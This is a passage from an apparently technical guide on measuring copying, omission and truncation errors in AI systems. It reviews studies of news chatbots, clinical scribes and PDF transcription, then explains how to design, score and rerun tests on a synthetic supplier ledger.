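The 45% figure, which news reports usually repeat, is a poor measure of copying errors because sourcing problems contributed most to it, and these include answers that gave no source at all. More than half of the significant sourcing problems came from Gemini. The other three assistants had a significant issue of some kind in about 34% of their answers.

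The last row comes closest to measuring copying errors, because a direct quote should match its source word for word. Among answers with quotes, the share with a significant fault ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. These rates are per answer, and an answer can contain several quotes, so the rate per quote is unknown.

Some of the faulty quotes were substitutions. A BBC article quoted a union leader as saying that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000. Perplexity put "drastic pay reductions" inside the quotation marks instead. The change is hard to notice because the amount and the general meaning stayed the same. ChatGPT made an error closer to misretrieval. It attributed a real quote about a minerals deal to President Zelensky, although the source correctly named Ukraine's economy minister as the speaker. In other cases, the journalists couldn't find the quote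 anywhere.

According to the report's appendix, 288 of the 464 answers with a significant factual error misreported an article that the assistant had cited from the reviewer's own organisation. That is about 11% of all answers, and the reviewers could check these cases against their own text. The figure includes both copying errors and misunderstandings. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration, but the BBC article it cited said that the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The model may have misread the order of events or lost a detail while shortening the text, and we can't tell which from the answer.

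The BBC had run a smaller version of the study six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, even though the second round used free products and the first had used paid versions of three of the four. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers, so the drop in accuracy problems could be due to chance.

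### Later studies of news answers

When EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It doesn't seem to have published another round by the following July, when Advanced Television's news item *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

In a Polish replication, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, Markowska (2026) asked three assistants 60 questions each and got similar results. Of the answers, 46% had at least one significant issue and 19% had serious accuracy problems. Her 27% figure for sourcing problems is probably not comparable to the EBU's 31%, because it averages only ChatGPT (38%) and Perplexity (17%). The table entry for Gemini is just "no sources", which the EBU would have counted as a significant problem. If every Gemini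 answer lacked a source, the average for all three would be about 52%.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) got a much more favourable result in a larger study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, by asking a narrower question. On each of 14 days in February, they gave six chatbots with web search the same multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC articles in six languages, 2,100 questions in total. Each question was about a specific detail, such as a date, a place or a number of people.

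| Chatbot | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 |

These scores don't contradict the EBU's, because the EBU counted errors that a chatbot could make even when it chose the right date, such as citing the wrong page, misquoting a minister or leaving out the context.

Multiple-choice questions also hide copying errors, because the chatbot picks a value instead of writing it. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, the best chatbots' scores fell by 11% to 13%, and the average drop was 16% to 17%. Part of the drop comes from losing the chance to guess, since picking at random would get one question in five right. It isn't clear how much of the rest was due to miscopying.

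More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbots found the wrong source or no relevant source. When they found the right article, they almost always extracted the right answer. Results were weakest in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. In Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. An English page about the same event may give a different figure from the Hindi article, so a chatbot could copy its source accurately and still give the wrong answer.

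Chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored only 19% to 70% when the researchers slightly altered a fact in the question. The worst accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Office users make similar mistakes, such as asking about the March invoice when the supplier sent it in April.

ChatEurope (2026), a project by European media companies, runs a chatbot that answers only from a curated set of articles. It received nearly 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team first chose the fastest model it could get, but the answers left out details from the articles, so it switched to a slower, more capable one. It reports a clear improvement but gives no error rate. The search was also more likely to select articles from the wrong period when users asked general questions.

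### Omissions in clinical notes

Many doctors now use an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Most accounts of these products report omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found deleted words or omissions in all six. But the study recorded only whether each kind of error occurred at least once, so a scribe that dropped one word gets the same result as one that dropped something from every note.

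*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group's introduction of a scribe, describes omissions as the most common error in earlier research. Doctors and other staff in the group checked a random selection of their own notes and found omissions and invented content infrequently. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note before submitting it. However, self-checking may well undercount omissions in particular, because a doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned dizziness can't notice that it is missing from the note.

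A simulated test found the opposite pattern. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that uses video as well as sound to record which medicines a patient takes. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%. Only 10 of these were omissions. The other 36 were wrong entries:

| Type of wrong entry | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details | 11 | A prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies |
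| Name of the medicine | 8 | Dutasteride/tamsulosin recorded as solifenacin/tamsulosin |
| Strength or form | 8 | 145 mg recorded as 160 mg |
| Clinical notes | 5 | – |
| Dosing directions | 2 | – |
| Reason for taking the medicine | 2 | – |

The camera may explain some of the difference, as the title suggests. The type of record probably matters too. A medication history has definite entries for name, strength and dose, so a gap is easy to define. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and general healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which should keep what people said, from a clinical note, which requires decisions about what to leave out. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a remark missing from an ordinary note is an error.

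Published rates for invented content also depend on how it is defined. *Beyond human ears*, another review, mentions rates of around 1% to 3%, but says that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and other inconsistencies. If a company compares two scribes on such figures, the difference may come from the definitions used.

A simple count of errors also gives a wrong date of birth the same weight as a missed allergy. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in July and August 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of them. They looked for omissions, accidental inclusions, invented content and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if uncorrected. Severity ratings are a better basis for deciding whether to use a product, but a sample of this size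 can easily miss rare errors. If one note in 1,000 contained a dangerous omission, a random sample of 356 would have a 70% chance of containing none.

The pilot also used the vendor's figure for how much of each note the physicians had edited. Collecting this figure takes much less work than reviewing the notes, but it is far less informative. An unedited sentence may be correct, or the physician may not have read it, and when a note omits something, there is no sentence to edit.

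Doctors notice an error more easily when it looks odd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, reports that an AI scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. Anyone reading the note would notice that mistake. The same scribe once added advice to continue chemotherapy when a patient had only described an earlier cancer, and a hurried reader could miss that error. Both are anecdotes, and the clinic gives no error rate.

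### Transcribing a 317-page report

A medical note condenses its source, so it's often unclear what a perfect one would contain. Converting a PDF to text has a stricter standard, since every word should stay the same. In *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible reading formats, compares nine tools on the final report of a Canadian commission of inquiry. Several of the tools use vision models, which read an image of the page. The comparison covers only about 70,000 words of the report, so the two million in the title apparently counts the same text again for each run.

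The test had four steps:

1. The testers exported the text stored inside the PDF with Acrobat Pro, to serve as the reference.
2. They kept paragraphs of at least 100 characters, left out tables, and matched each reference paragraph with its counterpart in the converted version. This gave 1,404 pairs for Google's Gemini Flash 3.5, the main model in the test.
3. They compared each pair word by word.
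4. They checked the remaining differences by eye against the printed page.

At first, 3.34% of the words differed, but most of the differences came from errors in the stored reference text. About 478 words had a stray hyphen from a line break, about 175 had a wrong letter, such as "COvID", and some words were run together. A screen reader would read these errors aloud to a blind user, even though the page looks correct. These errors don't account for all of the roughly 2,300 differences that 3.34% implies. The testers don't itemise the rest, but they discarded differences caused by faulty matching.

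Gemini made four confirmed errors, about one in 17,500 words. It corrected a typo and a grammar mistake, changed the spelling of a place name in the Mi'kmaq language, and turned the surname "Mae" into "Mac". The testers use the term "silent normalisation" for corrections like the first two, where the model tidies the text without marking the change.

The original prompt hadn't told Gemini to copy word for word. The testers added an instruction to transcribe the text character for character, even where it was clearly wrong, and ran the conversion five times. The five runs contained five errors in all, and one run had none.

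| Tool | Reads | Errors after checking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuPDF | Stored text | Same faults as the reference | "COvID" |
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | Page image, no language model | 7, or 1 with French switched on | "Utøya" became "Utoya" |
| Gemini, original prompt | Page image | 4 | "Mae" became "Mac" |
| Gemini, stricter prompt | Page image | 0 to 2 per run | "came" became "come" |
| Marker | Page image | 7 in every run, plus occasional misreadings | "denturist" became "dentist" |
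| PaddleOCR-VL | Page image | About 8 to 12 per run | "11:30" became ":30" |
| Mistral OCR | Page image | The place name wrong 3 to 5 times per run, plus other changes | "Portapique" became "Portuguese" |
| Equalify Reflow | Stored text and page image | About 260 changed quotation marks and up to 4 changed words per run | "Highway 4" became "Highway 2" |

Some errors appeared in every run, but others were intermittent. Marker wrote "dentist" in all seven of its runs, while Reflow got the highway number wrong in only one of five. Running a conversion twice and comparing the results would probably catch the wrong highway number, but not the "dentist" error. Comparing the results with those of a tool without a language model, such as FineReader, would catch that error, since FineReader had no tendency to prefer the more familiar word. Marker also dropped a letter from a web address, which would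 break the link.

The DAISY Consortium concludes that the stricter prompt made Gemini safe on names, places and facts. This slightly overstates the result, because two of the five runs changed the spelling of a Mi'kmaq proper noun. The change may not matter to a reader, but it would affect a program that searches for the name.

A more serious limit is that the test compares only the paragraphs it can match. If a tool had skipped a whole page, the comparison would have left out the paragraphs on that page. The testers don't report how many reference paragraphs went unmatched. The test therefore gives good evidence that the best tools rarely change a word in the paragraphs they keep, but not that they keep every paragraph. It also leaves out headings, other short text, and tables, where a business document has most of its numbers. The test used a single well-printed report, so its results may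 not hold for scanned invoices.

### One missing clause, six possible causes

In many systems, conversion is only the first step. Suppose a company uploads its contract with Corvo Freight to a tool that fills in a spreadsheet of contract terms. Clause 31 requires the supplier to give sixty days' notice before raising its prices, but the tool leaves the cell for this notice period empty, as it would if the contract had no such clause.

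| Stage | How clause 31 can disappear | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The product keeps only the first part of the file | Compare the length of the saved text with the original |
| Text extraction | The clause is on a scanned page, and the software reads only stored text | Search the extracted text for "sixty days" |
| Splitting | The software cuts the text into passages, and a cut separates the heading "Price changes" from the sentence with the number | Read the passages on both sides of the cut |
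| Search | The search returns the clause about ending the contract, which also mentions notice | Read the passages that the search returned |
| Model | The model receives clause 31 and overlooks it | Look for the clause in the model's full input |
| Output parser | The model writes "sixty", but the program that fills in the spreadsheet accepts only digits | Read the model's answer before the program processes it |

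The spreadsheet looks the same in all six cases, but they need very different fixes. A better model would help in only one case, or perhaps two if it wrote the number in digits.

To find the cause of a missing clause, a tester needs the saved output of every stage. The error is at the first stage whose input contains the clause but whose output does not. A later stage may also have a fault, so the tester has to fix the first one and run the contract through the pipeline again.

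A fault can also start at one stage and appear at another. The stored text in the DAISY report ran the words "Mass Casualty Commission" together, so a search for the separate words might not find that passage. Someone who looked only at the search results would blame the search, although the extraction caused the failure. Similarly, Suzgun and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program still couldn't read its format after three more attempts. That is reasonable for measuring a whole product, but such an answer may have contained the right fact.

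Many products don't let customers see the stages between upload and answer, but customers can still compare the results of pasting a contract into the chat and uploading it as a file. If the tool finds clause 31 in the pasted text but misses it in the uploaded file, the fault probably lies in the upload, the extraction or the search. Suzgun and colleagues made a similar comparison by switching off web search. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, which shows how much the chatbots relied on web search.

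The finding that most news chatbot errors begin in the search may not hold for contracts, because a news chatbot has to pick one article from the whole web, whereas the contract tool searches a single file. The share of errors that begin at each stage depends on the system, as it did with the memory systems for agents.

### A document cut short without warning

Input truncation is especially hard to notice when the model is giving an opinion, such as a review, because there is no fixed list of items to count. Bryan's blog post *Silent Truncation* (2026) describes such a case. It is a single unverified account. Bryan drafted the post with an AI model's help, and it doesn't reproduce the conversations it describes.

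According to the post, Bryan asked Mistral's model, on the company's Vibe platform, to review a technical document of about 243,000 characters. Vibe gave the model only about the first 45,000, less than a fifth, and cut the text off mid-sentence. That part covered the historical background, and the design Bryan wanted reviewed came later. The model still wrote a confident review and didn't warn him that text was missing.

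Bryan noticed the problem only with a sixth document, when the model discussed the first half in detail and never mentioned the second. Asked directly, the model replied that the limit was about 46,666 characters and that the earlier documents had been incomplete too. A model's statement about its own software is weak evidence because it may be a guess. Stronger evidence is that the text was cut off when it was uploaded as a file or supplied as a link, but not when it was pasted in. If Bryan's account is accurate, the limit was in the software that reads files and links, because the model could take in the whole text.

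Bryan doesn't cite any Mistral documentation that confirms the limit. OpenAI and Ollama publish limits for their own products, as described earlier, and Bryan's 45,000 characters would be roughly 11,000 tokens of English, which is between the two. This makes Bryan's account of what happened on Vibe believable but doesn't confirm it.

Bryan recommends asking the model a question that only the end of the document can answer. This would have exposed the cut in this case, but it would miss a cut made by software that drops the oldest text first, since the end would still be there. It could also give false reassurance in a product that searches the file, because the search may fetch the last page but not the middle. Questions about several parts of the document are safer.

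The post mentions a related problem with uploads. Several products silently ignored a file because of its extension, and the reviews never referred to it. The products accepted the same file once Bryan had renamed it to end in .txt.

### Errors that nobody reported

Reports from real use include only errors that someone noticed, so they overrepresent strange ones like "plantenzorg" and underrepresent ones that are harder to spot, such as a missing sentence or a slightly wrong dose.

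Most of these studies also tested models that are now old. The EBU tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the clinical pilot dates from 2024, so the reported rates may be too high for current products. But companies don't always use the newest model, and the free version of a chatbot may run on a weaker model than the one the developer advertises. Faults outside the model can also survive an upgrade. For example, a file reader that stops at 45,000 characters will still stop there if a better model reads its output.

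None of these studies covers changed identifiers or lost lines of code in software work. The experiments on number lists in code and the simulated editing of Python files remain the better guide to those errors, even though their results were quite different. A company that uses version control could measure the errors itself by comparing its code with earlier versions.

### How people compare

People also leave things out of medical records. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that missing data is particularly common in existing intensive care records. An AI scribe's note may therefore be better than the one it replaces even if it omits something.

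However, there are few fair comparisons with people. The EBU's journalists didn't rate human-written answers to the same questions, and the DAISY test compared software only with other software. The study of medication histories used a human record as the reference and counted every difference as the scribe's error, so we can't tell from its 2% whether a second person would have done better.

The studies collected in *For the record* had mixed results. AI-written letters scored higher than letters written by hand, but AI-written reports on dental X-rays contained fewer findings than reports by students. Reviewers approved notes most often when a clinician and an AI system had drafted them together. This last result is probably the most relevant to practice, because the clinician who signs a note can still correct it. The errors that matter to a patient are those that remain after the clinician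 signs, and a study that scores only the first draft doesn't measure them.

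## Designing test inputs and tasks

Suppose a company wants a system to convert each line of a 400-line supplier ledger into a record for its payment program. The company can test the system on ledgers whose correct records are known, and so count even the errors that reviewers would miss in the system's real output.

### What has to survive

The ledger has the same four columns as the five-line example: invoice, supplier, amount and date. The company begins by writing down what must come through intact:

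- Every line produces exactly one record.
- Invoice numbers and amounts keep every digit.
- Each amount stays with its own supplier, invoice number and date.
- The records keep the ledger's order if a later step, such as a running balance, depends on it.

The third requirement needs a separate check, because swapping two suppliers' amounts doesn't change the line count, the total or the list of values.

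The company also has to decide which changes of form it will accept. The payment program may want 1,250.00 as 1250.00, but an invoice number such as 00417 must keep its leading zeros. In *ExtractBench*, a test of turning business documents into structured data, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find unclear rules. They had systems from different developers read the same real documents and examined every disagreement. They rewrote the description of the field if more than one reading was defensible, and had a reviewer settle the answer from the page if only one was. A company could do the same with a few real ledgers before it starts counting errors.

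### Building a ledger with a known answer

Checking 400 lines by hand is slow, and the checker may make mistakes, so it is easier to write the answer key before the document. For the long lists in ExtractBench, the researchers took records from a real filing, or generated records in the same style, so they knew every value in advance. They wrote a program to lay the records out as a PDF that looked like the original. They then ran several extraction systems on the PDF, and the disagreements exposed faults in the layout program.

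For the ledger test, the company can take records from a real ledger, add some difficult lines, and export the result with the software that produces its real ledgers. If suppliers sometimes send scans, the company can also print and scan the file, which doesn't change the correct answers.

| What to plant | Example | Error it may provoke |
|---|---|---|
| A unique value | A supplier called Heron Joinery, on line 212 only | Omission |
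| Near-duplicate lines | Two Harlow Paper invoices for 1,250.00 with different dates | Misretrieval, or a date from the wrong line |
| A repeated block | The same ten standing orders 30 times, with one amount changed in the 19th round | A skipped or duplicated block, or the usual amount in place of the changed one |
| Identifiers one character apart | INV-44Pv and INV-44pv | Substitution |
| A deliberate typing error | "Brandt Tolls" for Brandt Tools | An unrequested correction |
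| A missing item | A blank amount on line 88 | An invented amount |

The repeated block is modelled on the repeated patterns of Wen and colleagues. The company should also run a version without the invoice column to see how much the system depends on those unique numbers.

Identifiers that differ only in a capital letter test for a mistake that models do make. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues report a case in which a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but got the surrounding characters right. When the ledger contains both versions, this error produces another real identifier, so checking that every value occurs in the source won't catch it.

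The typing errors test for the silent normalisation described earlier. According to *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026), models sometimes also correct false statements as they copy. The company could therefore also plant a subtotal that doesn't match the lines above it, which the model should copy unchanged.

The planted lines should make up only a small part of an otherwise ordinary ledger, except in versions that test repetition. They are harder than normal lines, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate in production. The company should report errors on planted lines separately and run the same ledger without those lines for comparison.

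### Length, position and repetition

The next step is to vary the conditions. If most of the company's ledgers have about 400 lines and the longest has 800, a suitable grid would be:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Length | 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 lines |
| Position of the planted lines | First tenth, middle tenth, last tenth |
| Repetition | No standing orders, the usual share, 75% standing orders |

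This gives 36 combinations. Questions about a single line need all 36, but converting a full ledger needs only 12 kinds of ledger, because each one can have planted lines in all three positions. Testing the 1,600-line ledgers shows how well the system would handle longer ledgers if the company's business grows.

Testers have to vary position and length separately because different faults depend on them in different ways. Suppose the software that reads the file stops after 45,000 characters, as Bryan reported of one product. A line such as "INV-4417 | Harlow Paper | 1,250.00 | 3 March" takes 45 characters including the line break, so the software drops everything after line 1,000. A tester who planted values only at the end would see the 1,600-line ledgers fail and might blame their length, while one who planted them only in the middle, at line 800, would see no problem. Testing both positions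 at every length would suggest a cut between lines 800 and 1,600, which a few more markers in that range would locate.

If the middle tenth of the ledger has the highest error rate at every length, the likely cause is position within the input. If the error rate rises evenly throughout the ledger as it grows, length is the more likely cause.

Published results often mix these influences. In ExtractBench, the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages to 27.9% on those of more than 50. But the long documents weren't longer versions of the short ones, so the difference may come partly from their content. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking the same questions at 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and changing only the padding, which was chosen to share few names with the original text to keep it from affecting the answers.

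A test ledger needs two kinds of padding. Lines from suppliers that appear nowhere else in the ledger mainly add length, while extra invoices from a supplier in the planted lines, such as Harlow Paper, also make the planted lines harder to tell apart. If only the second kind causes errors, shortening the ledger may help less than separating the similar suppliers.

When a model copies a whole ledger, the last lines come late in both the input and the output, so an error there could result from their position in the input or from something the model wrote earlier. To separate these causes, the tester can ask for only lines 761 to 780 of an 800-line ledger. If the model copies these lines correctly on their own but not as part of the whole, the long output is the problem.

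The output limit must also be high enough for the whole answer. A record with its field names might take 40 tokens, so 1,600 records would take about 64,000. If the software allows fewer, the answer will stop early however well the model copies. The tester should record the limit and whether the output reached it. This information would have helped to interpret the results of Haque and colleagues.

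### Six tasks on the same ledger

The company cares most about converting the ledger, but a failed conversion doesn't show which step went wrong. Other tasks on the same file can help narrow down which step failed.

| Task | Instruction | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | Repeat the ledger exactly | Tests copying without a change of format |
| Copy into a format | Turn every line into a record | Adds the new format |
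| Reverse order | List the lines from last to first | Tests whether the model keeps its place when it can't simply continue |
| List every match | Give all Harlow Paper invoices | Tests whether the search is complete |
| Return the source passage | Quote the line that records the payment to Heron Joinery | Tests whether the model can point to its evidence |
| Repeated edits | Split the ledger by supplier and merge it again, several times | Shows how damage builds up, as in the round-trip tests |

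The first two tasks are most useful as a pair. If a model makes few errors in the plain copy but many in the records, the new format is probably causing trouble. A contract task in *When Copying Is Hard* shows why this comparison is needed. Models had to find a clause and copy it word for word into JSON, a common text format for structured data. Three small models got an average of 13.7% exactly right, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, got 56.0%. After the researchers trained the small models on examples of the task, their average rose to 95.0%, so most of their original errors didn't reflect a fixed limit on copying. The models may have used the wrong format or ended clauses in the wrong place. A plain-copy task would help distinguish these errors from ordinary copying errors.

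The number of fields may also matter. In a different benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, Ferguson and Pennington (2026) asked models to fill in a financial report with 369 fields, and none produced a valid file. The supplier ledger has only four fields per record, but a company that plans to add tax codes, bank details and cost centres should test with those fields included.

Asking a model to cite its source passage can reveal errors that checking only the answer would miss. Tang and colleagues divided their texts into numbered passages and had models cite the numbers that supported each answer. On a needle test, Llama 3.1 70B scored 94.6% for its answers but only 54.2% for its citations. GPT-4o scored 96.3% and 82.2%. These models date from 2024, so current scores may be much higher. Citations are still worth testing, because someone who follows a wrong one will find a passage that doesn't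 support the answer and may reject the answer even though it's correct.

For the last task, the company should use edits that people in its office request. The number of edits should match the longest chain of edits that occurs in practice.

### Testing the safeguards

Few companies would use a model to process a ledger without any other software, so the test should run the same ledgers through the model alone and through the complete system, then switch the safeguards on one at a time. Otherwise the company won't know which safeguard is helping, or what will happen if one stops working.

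In programmatic copying, the model writes a program that reads the ledger, so it doesn't retype the data. This should work well when every line has the same layout. In ExtractBench, coding agents, which can write and run programs, stayed more accurate on long documents than models that read the pages directly. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% overall and cost 27.8 cents a page. LlamaExtract, a specialised product, scored 95.6% at 8.1 cents a page, but its developers built the benchmark, so this ranking needs outside confirmation.

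However, the models that Laban and colleagues tested did slightly worse with tools and often retyped files instead of running code. A company should therefore check the logs to see whether the system ran a program or typed the values itself. The test ledgers should also contain some irregular lines, such as a supplier's name with a comma in it or a refund in brackets, because a program that misreads one such line will probably misread all others like it.

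Software can number the lines of a text, have the model return only the numbers of the relevant lines, and then fetch those lines itself. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with having the model retype sentences in answers to clinical questions. Recall is the share of the words in a reference answer that also appear in the system's answer.

| Guidelines | Average lines | Model | Recall, retyped | Recall, line numbers | Words, retyped | Words, line numbers |
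|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute care, London | 73 | gpt-oss 120B | 0.83 | 0.94 | 45 | 109 |
| Cancer care, Somerset | 438 | gpt-oss 120B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 41 | 147 |
| National | 881 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 66 | 223 |
| National | 881 | GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 0.94 | 69 | 441 |

Line numbers raised recall every time, but the increase was statistically significant only in the first and last rows. Much of the gain may come from longer answers, since the reference answers averaged only 28 to 39 words. The London test also favoured line numbers because the researchers built its reference answers by selecting lines from the guidelines.

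The comparison doesn't show how often the models misquoted a sentence when they retyped it. The main benefit of line numbers is that they guarantee every returned line is word for word correct. The model can still pick the wrong line, and near-duplicate lines in the test ledger are the best way to measure how often it does.

For a full conversion, the model could return a line number and an expense category for each line, while a program copies the other fields and lists any line numbers the model left out. The line numbers have to be visible in the text, because *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* describes the positions a model predicts without visible numbers as informed guesses. It also warns that adding numbers may lower performance by breaking up the text. The company can check this by running the plain copy with and without line numbers.

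**Control over the next token.** A company that runs its own model can change how the model selects each token. Zhang and colleagues built CopyGen, a small add-on that first checks how much of the latest output matches the source. It then proposes a stretch of source text to copy and tests each token in turn:

margin = score of the source token − highest score of any other token

CopyGen adds a small learned correction to the margin and stops copying at the first token where the result is zero or less. The correction can keep a token whose margin was just below zero, such as "IPv", or stop a copy that is about to run past the end of a passage.

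Across four tasks and three small models, CopyGen raised the share of exact copies from 51.9% to 70.3%. On the contracts, the task most like filling in records, it reached only 23.6%. Simpler rules didn't help on average. One rule that restricted the model to text from the source did well on program code but got no contracts right, because the clauses had to go inside JSON. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) points out that customers who use a model through a provider's API can't add such controls.

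**Targeted edits.** To correct one line, a model can give the old text and its replacement, and software changes only that passage. The rest of the file stays the same as long as the software finds the right place. In the ledger, "Harlow Paper, 1,250.00" matches at least two lines, so the software could change the wrong one.

Some coding tools make this riskier by accepting inexact matches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine methods of finding the old text, starting with an exact match. One of the later methods looks for a passage with the same first and last lines and, if several fit, accepts a middle section with a similarity score as low as 0.3. If every week in the ledger begins and ends with the same standing order, and the model slightly misquotes the week it is editing, the tool could change a different week. The repeated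 blocks in the test ledger are a good way to check for this error.

Targeted edits may also be harder for the model to write. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) compared several formats for changing program code. Formats that located the change by line number were less accurate than one that quoted just enough surrounding text to identify the place uniquely. Quoting at least three lines of context on each side improved accuracy further, but a model trained to rewrite the whole program was still more accurate. These results are compatible with those for numbered guidelines, because selecting a line to quote is easier than writing a correct edit. The study measured whether the new code was correct, but a ledger test also has to count unwanted changes to other lines.

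The company's software might compare the line count, the total and the invoice numbers with the original ledger before releasing a payment. These checks need testing too. Wu and Wu gave their scoring program 50 correct files, 50 unedited files and 50 files that combined the correct edit with an unrelated one. The program accepted all the correct files and rejected the rest.

For the ledger, a tester can damage a perfect set of records in known ways, such as by deleting a record, repeating another, swapping two amounts or correcting "Brandt Tolls". The share of damaged files that the software stops measures how well the checks catch these errors, but not errors the tester didn't think of, so any new kind found in real use should be added to the set. The set should also include some correct files, because staff may start to ignore software that often raises false alarms.

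### Prompts and leaked answers

A small change in wording can alter what a model leaves out. Ive and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question safely. Doctors found a major omission in 16.7% of the answers from this prompt and in none from the line-number prompt. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the request for brevity may not be the only cause.

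The company should test the prompt it plans to use and a few plausible alternatives. One might include an instruction to keep spelling mistakes, another might include an instruction for handling blank amounts, and a third might place the instructions after the ledger. The company should choose between the prompts using one set of ledgers and measure the winner on another, because the winner's lead on the first set may be partly luck.

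Models may also do well on a benchmark because its questions were in their training data or contain shortcuts, as Tang and colleagues warn. A public ledger, such as Hack Club's, could be in a model's training data. Inventing new suppliers, amounts and invoice numbers for each test greatly reduces this risk. The invoice numbers should have irregular gaps, because a model can produce INV-4419 after INV-4418 without reading it. The tester can also ask the questions without supplying the ledger. If the model still answers many of them correctly, the questions are too easy to guess or the answers have leaked.

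### When to run the test again

A result applies to one combination of model, prompt and harness. A newer model may improve on some tasks and get worse on others, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved questions to the middle of an 8,000-token prompt. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost fewer points than its predecessor, MiMo-v2-Flash, on maths problems (8 against 12) but more on science questions (22 against 6). Each score came from only 50 questions, so chance may explain part of the difference.

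Safeguards that work with one model don't always work with another. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) tested how well models could apply edits written as pairs of old and new text, and one model scored 0.97 while another scored zero. A company that changed models without retesting could break a working edit tool.

The company should therefore rerun the ledger test whenever the model, the prompt or any part of the harness changes, including the software that reads files. A hosted product may change without notice, so the company should also run a small version of the test on a fixed schedule. Each run should include some ledgers from earlier runs, for a fair comparison with the old system, and some new ones, in case the company has tuned its prompt to the old set. For every run, the company should save the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the output limit, the prompt, the harness version and the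 random seed that generated the ledgers. If the error rate jumps, it can restore the old settings one by one until the errors go away.

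## Scoring outputs and choosing a sample size

After running its test ledgers, a company needs a scoring program that separates correct outputs from faulty ones, and enough outputs to estimate how often the system will fail.

### Seven scores for one faulty copy

Suppose a model returns this copy of the five-line ledger:

| Line | Invoice | Supplier | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | INV-4417 | Harlow Paper | 1,250.00 | 3 March |
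| 2 | INV-4423 | Corvo Freight | 2,175.50 | 9 March |
| 3 | INV-4418 | Brandt Tools | 480.00 | 5 March |
| 4 | INV-4417 | Harlow Paper | 1,250.00 | 3 March |
| 5 | INV-4436 | Dunmore Glass | 960.25 | 14 March |

The copy omits INV-4431, lists INV-4417 twice, swaps INV-4418 and INV-4423, and gives the wrong date for INV-4436, which should be 24 March. The table shows seven ways to score the copy, with each whole line counted as one item.

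| Measure | Result | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fails | None, but one wrong digit gets the same result as an empty file |
| Line count | 5 of 5, passes | A wrong amount |
| Total | 6,115.75, passes | Two suppliers' amounts swapped |
| Precision and recall, ignoring duplicates | 75% and 60% | A line copied twice |
| Precision and recall, keeping duplicates | 60% and 60% | Lines in the wrong order |
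| Edit distance | 4 line changes | A small but serious change, if the tester allows small differences |
| Reversed pairs | 1 of 6 | A missing line |

The copy has four different lines, and three of them are in the ledger, so precision is 3/4. The ledger has five lines, so recall is 3/5. If duplicates count, the copy has five lines and only one of the two INV-4417 lines can match, which lowers precision to 3/5.

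Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Testers often count these edits by character instead of by line, which can make a serious error look trivial. Replacing the INV-4431 line with a second INV-4417 line changes only four characters, or about 0.02% of a 400-line ledger.

To check the order, the program takes the invoices that appear in both texts and counts the pairs whose order has changed. Here, four invoices form six pairs, and only one pair, INV-4418 and INV-4423, is reversed. This count uses the first INV-4417 line. Using the second would give three reversed pairs, so the program needs a fixed rule for which duplicate to use.

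Exact match is the best way to decide whether a copy passes, provided the reference comes from the original file. The other measures help explain what went wrong.

### Aligning a copy with its source

Edit distance counts the changes between two texts but doesn't show which errors caused them. To identify the errors, a program can align the texts with the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which Veitsman and colleagues used on copies of Lorem Ipsum. The algorithm finds the pairing of lines with the highest total score. A simple scoring rule gives 1 point for each matching pair and −1 for each mismatched pair or unpaired line.

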